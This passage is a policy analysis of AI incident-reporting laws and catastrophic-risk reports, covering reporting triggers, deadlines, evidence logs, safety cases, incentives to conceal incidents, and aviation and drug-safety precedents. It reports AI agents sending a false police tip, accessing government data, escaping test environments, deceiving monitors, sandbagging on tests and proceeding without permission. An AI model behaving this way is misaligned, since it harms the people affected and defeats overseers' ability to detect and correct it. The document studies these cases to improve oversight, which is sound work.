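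Moran's approach reduces the number of reports, but officials would not learn how often developers were relying on their last safeguard. Under international rules, aviation authorities take a broader approach and investigate near misses without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the think tank GovAI, also recommends covering near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports, according to Hoefer.

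Others would keep near-miss reporting voluntary. A supporter of a federal incident database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, suggested mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, with voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests rewarding companies that voluntarily report near misses, for example by limiting their liability. Voluntary reporting would spare officials a lot of paperwork, but companies with especially embarrassing near misses would have the least reason to take part.

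A trigger that applies to one event at a time can also miss harm that builds up. If a shopping agent makes an unauthorized $40 purchase in each of 5,000 accounts, no single purchase looks significant, but together they cost customers $200,000. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes draft European guidance on high-risk AI systems for assuming that one system causes one event. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit agreement. The EU's rules for financial firms partly address the problem by adding up related computer incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule would cover the shopping agent, but it would not specify which company should report when several companies' agents had caused the harm together.

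### Missed events and excess reports

The choice between a narrow and a broad trigger depends partly on how many extra reports officials can handle. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 1,000 anomalies in three months. Ten are serious, meaning that an expert with all the facts would want the government to know about them. The other 990 are broken tools, misunderstood instructions and minor overreach.

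Under a narrow trigger that requires physical injury or major damage, the developer files three reports, which cover two of the ten serious events. Under a broad trigger that covers any uninstructed action beyond the agent's limits, it files 300 reports, which cover nine of the ten. An official needs two hours to study each report.

In a third version, the developer sends a short notice for each of the 300 events. Officials spend ten minutes on each notice and ask for full reports on the 30 that worry them most. They pick out eight of the serious events and spend six hours on each full report.

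| Trigger | What the developer sends | Serious events officials study | Serious events missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 reports | 2 | 8 | 6 hours |
| Broad | 300 reports | 9 | 1 | 600 hours |
| Broad, with short notices first | 300 notices, then 30 full reports | 8 | 2 | 230 hours |

With the broad trigger, officials read 297 more reports to learn of seven more serious events, which is about 85 hours of reading per additional event. That is worth the time if one of the seven is an early sign of an attack on a power grid. Even if officials overlooked six of the nine serious reports because of the volume, they would still learn of more serious events than under the narrow trigger. The broad trigger would be harder to defend if it captured only three of the ten serious events, or if the office had one employee to cover 20 developers.

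Another weakness of the narrow trigger is that the developer has to work out whether an event qualifies before telling anyone about it. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether an agent deceived it, or whether the risk to the public has grown, until somebody has investigated. They argue that the law should not require companies to have that information before they file, because reports should produce it.

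More reports do not necessarily mean more danger. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that reported harms could double because of worse systems, better detection, fuller reporting or wider use. Officials therefore need to know how much AI agents were used as well as how many incidents occurred. If a developer sends 300 notices about 3 million agent runs, the rate is one in 10,000. If it sends 600 the next quarter about 12 million runs, the number of notices has doubled but the rate has halved. Companies that report driverless-car crashes can also report miles driven. For AI agents, a law could require developers to report the number of runs or hours worked along with their incidents.

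### When the clock starts

The seven-day reporting period in Moran's bill starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, so a company can't wait until it is certain. But the bill doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If an engineer recognizes a break-in on Monday and the legal department hears about it on Friday, the company may argue that the seven days began on Friday.

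If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, the government may not learn of an incident until long after it happens. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days, according to TechRadar. If the tip had been reportable under Moran's bill, Anthropic could have waited until around 5 October, 11 weeks after the event, to tell the government and still met the deadline.

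A law could instead count the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer should have known about the incident. Companies would then gain no extra time by neglecting their monitoring. However, a developer might not learn that it had missed a deadline until a court decided, perhaps years later, what a careful company would have noticed. Nervous companies might report everything to avoid that risk.

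Keeping the discovery clock and adding a separate duty to monitor may be simpler. The October guidance recommends that developers watch agents' actions, reasoning and network traffic, and test whether the monitors work. A law could also require each report to give both the event date and the discovery date, so that officials could spot companies that were slow to notice problems. Moran's bill requires the discovery date but does not separately list the event date, though Commerce could add it.

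Some delays happen after the company learns of an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to data held by Services Australia, a government agency. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only in mid-September. A deadline of seven days after discovery would have required a report by 7 September at the latest. The Australian government has since agreed to consider requiring companies to report within set times, possibly for a model's misbehavior as well as cyber incidents.

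### A short notice, then a full report

The right deadline depends on what the recipient will do with the report. Police or a power company may be able to limit the damage if they learn of an incident within hours, while researchers comparing a year's incidents can wait a month for a better account. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes a 24-hour deadline for every incident, so that an agency can coordinate emergency containment. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act allowed 15 days, which the July version shortened to 72 hours.

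Arnold and Llerena would reserve the fastest deadlines for a small group of severe events. They think developers could have more time to report many others, including the July breach of Hugging Face. If writing a report would interfere with containing the incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and a thorough report once the event is over or when officials ask for one.

Moran's bill has the same basic structure. The developer's first report only has to include what it knows at the time, and supplemental reports follow as it learns more. The bill requires Commerce to set a faster deadline for imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm, but does not say how fast. Congress could specify a deadline in the bill, such as 24 hours, so that companies would not have to wait for Commerce's rules to learn it.

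Staged reports also make it easier to correct early mistakes. Larch's developer might believe on the first day that the model had entered one company's network, then find by the tenth day that it had entered four more. The developer could warn the first company promptly without claiming to know the full extent of the damage.

### What evidence developers should keep

The accuracy of a full report depends on the records behind it. An AI model may respond differently to the same task each time, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident by repeating the task. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems participants raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the state laws require reports without specifying what evidence companies must keep.

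The October guidance is much more specific. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes what developers should preserve, to the extent that an investigation needs it:

- the model's weights and the intermediate copies saved during training;
- the software environment in which the agent was working;
- logs from the test environment and the network;
- actions and tool requests that the system rejected;
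- time-stamped, tamper-resistant records of what the agent did and of its reasoning traces, the text it generated while working out what to do.

People should verify the key facts, and the developer should cross-check them with models from a different family, which are less likely to repeat the errors or false statements of the model under investigation.

Blocked actions matter because they help officials estimate how often an agent might succeed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that none of the material it audited recorded enough to make such an estimate. It recommends one record per attempt, including blocked attempts.

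Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in 100 separate runs. It succeeds at the first attempt in two runs, stops after failing in 58, and tries again in 40, of which four succeed. The success rate rises from 2% at the first attempt to 10% (4 out of 40) at the second. A report that gave only the total, six escapes in 100 runs, would hide this increase, and officials would not see the value of shutting down an agent after its first failed attempt.

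Investigators also need a method for finding causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes an experiment that used language models to suggest possible causes from incident reports. The experiment used fault-tree analysis, which works backward from a failure to the conditions that could have produced it. The paper also describes a 2025 framework for AI agents that borrows from the study of human error and traces failures through the wider system. It describes incident analysis in AI safety as being at an early stage, so legislators would be wise to require the underlying records without prescribing a method of analysis.

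### Who should receive the reports

Moran's bill sends reports to the Commerce Department, which could share them with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Arnold and Llerena also consider the federal government the natural recipient of reports on national security matters, because states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with them. They criticize state laws that limit what officials can share about companies' internal use of models. Whichever office receives the reports will need staff who can judge them, or outside specialists to help.

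The bill does not require the developer to tell the victim. The October guidance recommends notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through. It also recommends sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' investigators. Making these steps mandatory would help a company whose network Larch had entered change its passwords while Commerce was still reviewing the report.

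Companies and agencies that use AI models will notice some failures that developers miss. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made this point on 28 October when he proposed an international pilot for sharing incident reports, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He suggested that countries first agree on common incident categories and what information to share.

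In *AI Incidents*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose a standard template for mandatory reports that could also guide voluntary reports and reports from the public. If a power company and Larch's developer both used it, officials could more easily tell that both reports described the same break-in. Moran's bill would require only the developer to report.

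## What should a catastrophic-risk report contain?

Some of the harms that worry legislators could be catastrophic the first time they happen. If officials relied on incident reports alone, they might not learn that a model could help someone release a pathogen until someone had used it to do so.

A risk report can warn officials sooner and give other people time to prepare. Larch broke into the replica power network through software flaws that nobody knew about. If its developer reported the flaws five weeks before release, officials could help power companies fix them before any customer could use Larch to find them.

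Starting early also helps preserve records. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten. Its signatories therefore agree to document such information in advance.

### From the harm to the remaining risk

Companies that sign the EU Code send the AI Office a "Model Report" on each new model that poses systemic risk. A report on Larch to that standard would begin by describing the harm the model could cause. Signatories must look for any systemic risks their model poses, and must always consider four kinds: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. "Cyberattack" is too vague to assess,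 so Larch's developer might specify an attack that cuts off power to a city of two million people for a week in winter.

The developer then has to explain how Larch could cause the blackout. A criminal might open an account and ask Larch to attack the grid. A thief might copy the weights and run the model without its safeguards. Larch might also attack on its own initiative while doing maintenance for a power company. A filter that refuses hacking requests would help against the criminal but not the thief, so a report that left out theft would make the filter look more useful than it is.

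Signatories must also report all the relevant results of their capability tests, explain how they ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples. Testers must try at least as hard as a likely attacker would to bring out the model's abilities. If they gave Larch ten minutes and no software tools, officials would learn very little from its failure to break in.

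The report also has to describe the safeguards and their limitations, and compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the model at its most capable. Officials can then see how much depends on the safeguards working.

Estimating the remaining risk is partly arithmetic. Suppose the developer expects 200 serious attempts a year to use Larch against a power grid, and its testers failed in all 300 of their varied attempts to get past the filter. A filter that let through 1% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the developer cautiously assumes that 1% get through, which is two a year. If one in 20 of those would cause a blackout, the expected number of blackouts is 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year, or an average of one every ten years.

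But real attackers may be more patient than the testers. If 5% of their attempts got through, the estimate would rise to one blackout every two years. The European Commission's Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people learn to defeat. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, such as someone publishing a way past Larch's filter. The Code doesn't require numbers, so a developer may instead rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", which is harder for others to check.

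### How a safety case differs from a list of results

A developer could fill in all of these parts and still leave officials unsure whether the release should go ahead. A safety case addresses that question with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

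Suppose Larch's developer sends officials three results:

- Larch took control of the replica network in four of five attempts.
- The filter blocked all 300 attempts to get past it.
- Monitors caught 47 of 50 staged attacks.

The results look mostly reassuring, but they don't show whether Larch is safe to release. In a safety case, the developer would claim that customers can use Larch through the company's own servers without materially raising the risk of a blackout. It would concede that Larch is able to attack a power network, and then argue that:

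- customers cannot get Larch to attack, because the filter blocks them;
- if someone does get past the filter, monitors will raise the alarm and staff will close the account within an hour, long before a two-day attack could succeed;
- nobody can steal the weights and run Larch without the filter and monitors.

Officials can now see that the developer has offered no evidence about theft and that the monitors missed three staged attacks. A faster version of Larch might also finish an attack before the staff responded. The argument also applies only to the stated use. If the developer published the weights, anyone could run Larch without the filter, so the developer would need a different safety case.

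A safety case can still mislead, because its author usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. The method is also unsettled for AI. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but it also sets out open research questions about how to construct and use them. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could deliberately underperform on tests. A low score on a hacking test would be weak evidence that such a model is safe.

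### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. OpenAI described making this documentation a safety case as an aspiration, and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

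The proposal includes a useful defense against one-sided arguments. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a different member of staff would look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if staff failed to acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time. If someone found a new flaw that undermined the case, the company would be ready to pause every affected run.

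The people with the veto would all work for the company that wants the model. Internal oversight bodies could read the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to verify it, but 卜 does not mention any duty to send it to a government. A legislature could require the developer to send it, along with the dissenting report. Officials would then start with a list of the safety case's weakest points, written by someone who knows the system.

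In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. The company had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

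### What the laws require and what companies publish

California requires much less detail than the EU Code. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. For risks from developers' internal use of their models, the act requires a summary only of "any assessment" they make. However, developers must follow their own published frameworks, which must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

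| Part of the report | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic risks as the act defines them | Four specified risks, plus any others the developer identifies |
| Route to the harm | Not specified | Results of modeling how the model could cause the harm |
| Capability tests | Summary of assessments and results | All relevant results, the methods and random samples |
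| Safeguards | Summary of steps taken under the developer's framework | Every safeguard and its limitations |
| Remaining risk | Not specified | Estimates, and reasons why the risk is acceptable |
| Uncertainty | Not specified | Assumptions, safety margins and conditions that would undermine the reasons |
| Readers | The public at release; state officials for internal use | AI Office in full; the public in summary where necessary |

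The EU Code's signatories must also describe how they expect to develop the model over the next six months. They update the report if a serious incident or near miss undermines their argument, and every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Without these requirements, a safety case written in January would be of little use for judging a model that had gained new tools and more training by June.

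Some companies publish more than California requires. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk from its models, considering both what the models could do and the measures in place to limit the danger. SB 53 does not expressly require companies to publish their view of the remaining risk. The published version of Anthropic's report, however, omits an entire appendix.

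Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found a lot of new and sometimes alarming information in it that the company did not have to disclose. He thought somewhat better of Anthropic as a result, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of a voluntary report can't test that assumption. Giving officials an unredacted copy, as the EU does, would show them what was deleted, but not evidence that the company never included. Officials or evaluators would need access to the model and the original test records to find that evidence.

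### When the report should be due

SB 53 allows a developer to publish its summary on the day it deploys a model. The EU Code sets a similar deadline. Under the Code, a company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim one. Officials could therefore receive the full argument for releasing Larch three weeks after customers started using it.

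If a report were due before training, an authority with the power to intervene could stop the developer from making the model or require better containment first. This could prevent the model's theft, or its escape during training. However, nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the developer would have to rely on forecasts, smaller models and evidence about its own security. OpenAI did something similar in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it gathered more evidence about the model's likely behavior from smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI also kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

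A developer could also report during training, when a model approaches a set level of capability. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass such a level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they depend on the company's internal code. Legislators would need a measure that others could reproduce before they required reports at set capability levels.

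If the report is due before internal use, an authority can stop employees from giving a dangerous model access to the company's systems. The report can include results from tests of the trained model, but those tests may miss problems that appear only in everyday work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure seen during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught them, and the company paused access while it developed new tests and safeguards. A report filed before internal use would probably have missed the same failures, so developers should have to update the report after staff have used the model for a few weeks.

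Existing rules are weak when a model is used internally. If Larch's developer began using it internally the day after filing a quarterly summary, California might not learn of the risks for three months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

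When a model is ready for release, the developer has the most evidence about it, and an authority can still keep it from the public. But blocking the release can't prevent theft or an accident inside the company, because the developer still has the model. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests showed more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to proceed without permission. According to thezvi, the company still hoped to train future models from the same base.

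A law could combine these dates. The developer would file a short plan before training, covering containment and expected abilities, then test results before internal use and a full safety case several weeks before release. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If outside evaluators started testing Larch immediately and took 20 business days, officials would have two of the six weeks before its planned release to read the results and decide what to do.

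### Who chooses the tests and the limits

The main objection to risk reports is that developers choose their own tests and decide how much danger is too much. Suppose Larch's developer had promised not to release any model that could take over a power network within three days. After seeing Larch do it in two days, the company could change the limit to one day. SB 53 would require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but does not appear to forbid the change. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that transparency alone is insufficient.

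Companies do rewrite their rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it replaced its safety policy with a third version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the company had broken promises many people had relied on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more sympathetic, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. It welcomed the new Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

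Systematically comparing companies' reports with their promises would help to show how often this happens. In a related comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the EU Code with the commitments and practices that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. That can show where the Code would require something new. To find out whether a company kept its promises, researchers would need to list each promise in its framework and look for evidence in the next report that the company kept it.

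Supporters of risk reports reply that independent evaluators can check the developer's work. SB 53 does little to ensure this, since it only requires large developers to summarize how much outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final act does not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the company's own rules for external review of Risk Reports. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers.

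The European Commission's Code goes further by generally requiring signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test the model. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate time and access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Evaluators must not depend on the company financially. The company can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than an earlier one it has already assessed as safe, or if it searches early and still can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

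Outside evaluators answer the objection about tests fairly well if they can design their own. If they only repeated the developer's tests, they could confirm that the filter blocked 300 attempts without noticing that all 300 were in English. They are less help in setting the limits. An evaluator may be able to estimate that Larch would cause one blackout every ten years, but technical skill doesn't settle whether a city should accept that risk. If the developer shouldn't decide either, a legislature or regulator has to set the limit.

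## How can a law get companies to report candidly?

When a developer finds a serious incident in its own logs and nobody outside the company knows about it, reporting it honestly may hurt the company more than staying silent. Legislators can change that by reducing the harm companies face for reporting, increasing the penalties for concealment, or making discovery more likely.

### What hiding an incident is worth

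A company gains by hiding an event when reporting it would cost more than the expected penalty for hiding it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the maximum fine is $1 million, as in California, and the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected fine is at most $500,000.

The fine often matters less to a company deciding whether to report than lawsuits and lost customers do. Suppose Larch, after its release, breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, and a patient is injured. The hospital knows its network was breached but not by what, and the developer thinks there is an even chance that investigators will trace the attack to Larch. If they do, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the developer $20 million. Writing a report would cost $100,000 in staff and lawyers' time.

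If the report became public, reporting would cost the developer $20.1 million. Hiding the attack has an expected cost of 0.5 × ($20 million + $1 million), or $10.5 million, which is $9.6 million less. The fine would have to exceed $20.2 million for reporting to cost less than hiding.

Now suppose officials keep the report secret. The story may still come out through the hospital's own investigators, but reporting no longer makes that more likely. Reporting costs $100,000 plus half of $20 million, or $10.1 million, slightly less than hiding. The developer faces the same risk of lawsuits either way, so it only has to compare the cost of the paperwork with the expected fine.

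| Terms of the law | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, public reports | $20.1 million | $10.5 million | Hide |
| Same, but a 90% chance of discovery | $20.1 million | $18.9 million | Hide |
| $30 million fine, public reports | $20.1 million | $25 million | Report |
| $1 million fine, confidential reports | $10.1 million | $10.5 million | Report, narrowly |
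| $30 million fine, confidential reports | $10.1 million | $25 million | Report |

Real managers don't know these numbers, and an exposed cover-up would probably anger juries and customers more than the original event. But the chance of discovery can be far below 50%. An outside victim may go public, as Hugging Face did five days before OpenAI revealed its part in the July attack, according to Arnold and Llerena. If Larch deceives its monitors inside the developer's own data center, there is no outside victim to reveal it. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $50,000, less than the cost of writing the report.

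Outsiders sometimes find more than companies have disclosed. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a dataset from the research group Transluce that moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025. The paper compares the gap to the "dark figure" in criminology, the crimes missing from police statistics.

### Protecting the report

A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer notes that the same details could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Confidentiality reduces this legal risk, and SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of California's public records.

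If the reports stayed secret, however, other hospitals would not learn to check their networks for Larch, customers could not choose a safer model, and voters could not tell whether officials had acted on them. An opinion piece in Independent Australia suggests a compromise in which regulators receive full confidential reports and the public gets standardized summaries of the pattern of incidents and the response to them.

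A confidential report can still end up in court, so the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 US law on cyberattacks, limits how courts and officials may use reports. Nobody may obtain a report, or documents created solely to prepare it, in a lawsuit or use them as evidence. Federal, state and local governments generally may not use information obtained only from the report to regulate or penalize the company that filed it. But the law doesn't protect records that the company created for any other purpose.

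In the hospital case, a rule like this would keep the developer's report from the patient's lawyers but let them demand the original logs. If an engineer had emailed a manager in March to warn that Larch was exceeding its limits, the lawyers could use that email too. The patient could still prove negligence, but it would take more work.

That gives the company a reason not to create such records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, warns that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and cites evidence of this from cyber insurance. Lawyers preparing clients for CIRCIA recommend involving legal counsel in assessing an incident, so that the assessment forms part of "a privileged internal investigation" (Mondaq, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*). Privilege can keep a lawyer's communications with a client out of court.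 The advice is ordinary and legal, but it may make engineers reluctant to write down plainly what caused the incident.

Some governments go further and separate reporting from punishment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes Indian guidelines for a national AI incident database under which reporting carries no threat of penalty. A related Indian proposal for the financial sector recommends tolerance toward companies that disclose in good faith.

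Immunity can shield negligence. If Larch's developer had ignored three warnings before the hospital attack, a full waiver would let it avoid any penalty by reporting the attack. Careful developers would then be paying for precautions that others could skip without penalty. A waiver is easier to defend if it excludes reckless conduct, serious injury and repeat failures, and if victims can still sue. But each exclusion makes a company less sure that it is protected, and its lawyers may advise it not to report.

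### Making concealment riskier

In the hospital case, a $30 million fine would make reporting cheaper than staying silent, even if reports were public. Fines set as a share of turnover, as in the EU, also continue to deter companies as they grow. But fines do little when discovery is very unlikely, since a 1% chance of a $30 million fine is an expected cost of only $300,000.

Heavy fines can also make reports less candid. A company that fears a penalty for any mistake will have its lawyers draft a first notice that admits as little as possible. Legislators can reduce this problem by reserving the largest penalties for concealment and lying, and by letting companies correct honest errors. The Frontier Model Forum says that overly broad triggers for mandatory reporting may discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings.

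If the duty covers only events the company knows about, Larch's developer could save money and lower its legal risk by monitoring less. As with the reporting clock, a law can remove that advantage by covering events a careful developer should have known about, or by requiring monitoring. But a should-have-known test is prone to hindsight bias, because after an injury, a warning among 10,000 alerts looks more obvious than it did at the time.

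The wording of the reporting trigger also matters. Under the EU Code, the company judges whether a near miss has undermined its safety argument. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, South Korean guidance for financial firms requires a report even if there is only concern that an incident may occur. This makes it harder for a company to justify not reporting, although supervisors will receive more false alarms.

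The easiest way to raise the chance of discovery is through employees, because they already know what happened. Suppose ten people at the developer know about the hospital attack, and each has a 7% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 80%. Employees influence one another, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

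Whistleblower protection works only if employees can rely on it. A worker who wins an unfair dismissal case three years later may still have lost their career. Contractors need protection too if they run many of the tests. The drawbacks include mistaken or malicious complaints and leaks of security details, which a secure official channel can limit. A company might also respond by telling fewer people about each incident, leaving out engineers who could have found the cause.

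Whistleblowers, auditors and courts need records. A duty to keep logs makes it harder for a company to deny an event or destroy the evidence, if the law also specifies what to record. Governments can penalize missing records without waiting for harm. Artiga-Purcell (2026), in *Defense Contractor Deal Shows Cyber Attestations' FCA Risk*, reports that two US defense contractors agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they lacked required cybersecurity controls and documentation, although the government's announcement described no breach.

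Logs are expensive to store, and an AI system's logs may contain users' medical questions, passwords and business plans. An archive of attempted attacks would also attract thieves. A law could require developers to keep full logs for a year and, after that, only the logs connected with suspicious events. This would protect more people's privacy than keeping everything, but an investigator might need a deleted conversation to understand an incident discovered later.

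Outside auditors can use the logs to look for events that the developer left out. If they examine a random fifth of its internal incident files, they have a 20% chance of finding any one hidden event. A developer that hides five events has a 67% chance of being caught (1 − 0.8⁵). Random checks are therefore better at catching repeated concealment than a single omission. They cost money, give more people access to sensitive systems, and work only if the auditors choose the sample.

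### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after a miscommunication between the pilots and air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. According to a presentation by NASA (2021), the pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. An article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives a harsher account, in which United reported the incident but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it didn't know what to do with the information.

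The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) followed in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily send it reports of mistakes and hazards. The FAA funds it, but NASA runs it, so people don't report directly to the agency that polices them.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may call the person who sent it to clarify details. They then remove all identifying information, return the part of the form with the person's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. A fully anonymous system would offer stronger protection, but analysts would have no one to call with questions.

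A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. The FAA also offers a limited waiver to someone who breaks a rule and reports it. The agency may still find that there was a violation, but it imposes no fine or license suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
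- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

These conditions answer much of the objection about negligence. The waiver lets a pilot who misreads an altitude once keep flying, but it doesn't cover deliberate violations or crashes. The final condition also prevents a pilot from gaining extra time to report by ignoring obvious signs of a mistake.

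By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports through the system and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. It received 106,087 reports in 2023, an average of 8,841 a month, up from about 400 a month at the start. After one alert in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake the area for an active taxiway.

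The numbers show that people will report their own mistakes when the terms are good, but not what share of mistakes they report, because nobody counts the unreported ones. ASRS also has no direct authority to fix a hazard and depends on others to act. Limited funding has also restricted what it does with reports. In an undated article, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them. The system's director said its funding had been flat since 1997.

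ASRS offers its waiver to individuals. Pilots can lose their licenses, so the waiver gives the people who know what happened a reason to report. AI engineers have no such license and are more likely to fear losing their jobs or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A similar system for AI would need to protect them against their employers as well as the government. It could supplement a company's duty to report but would be a poor replacement for it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that EU aviation law already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires officials to remove identifying details, and protects people who report honest mistakes.

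### Missing reports in drug safety

Doctors and other health professionals can tell regulators when they suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient. To find out how often they do, Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study let researchers compare the reactions found through intensive data collection with those that had reached a reporting system.

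The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, meaning that the regulator in a typical study received reports of six in every 100 drug reactions. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of specific serious or severe reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

Even life-threatening drug reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin detach from the body. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring program over six years. But staff at one Australian center filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so very low reporting rates are not inevitable.

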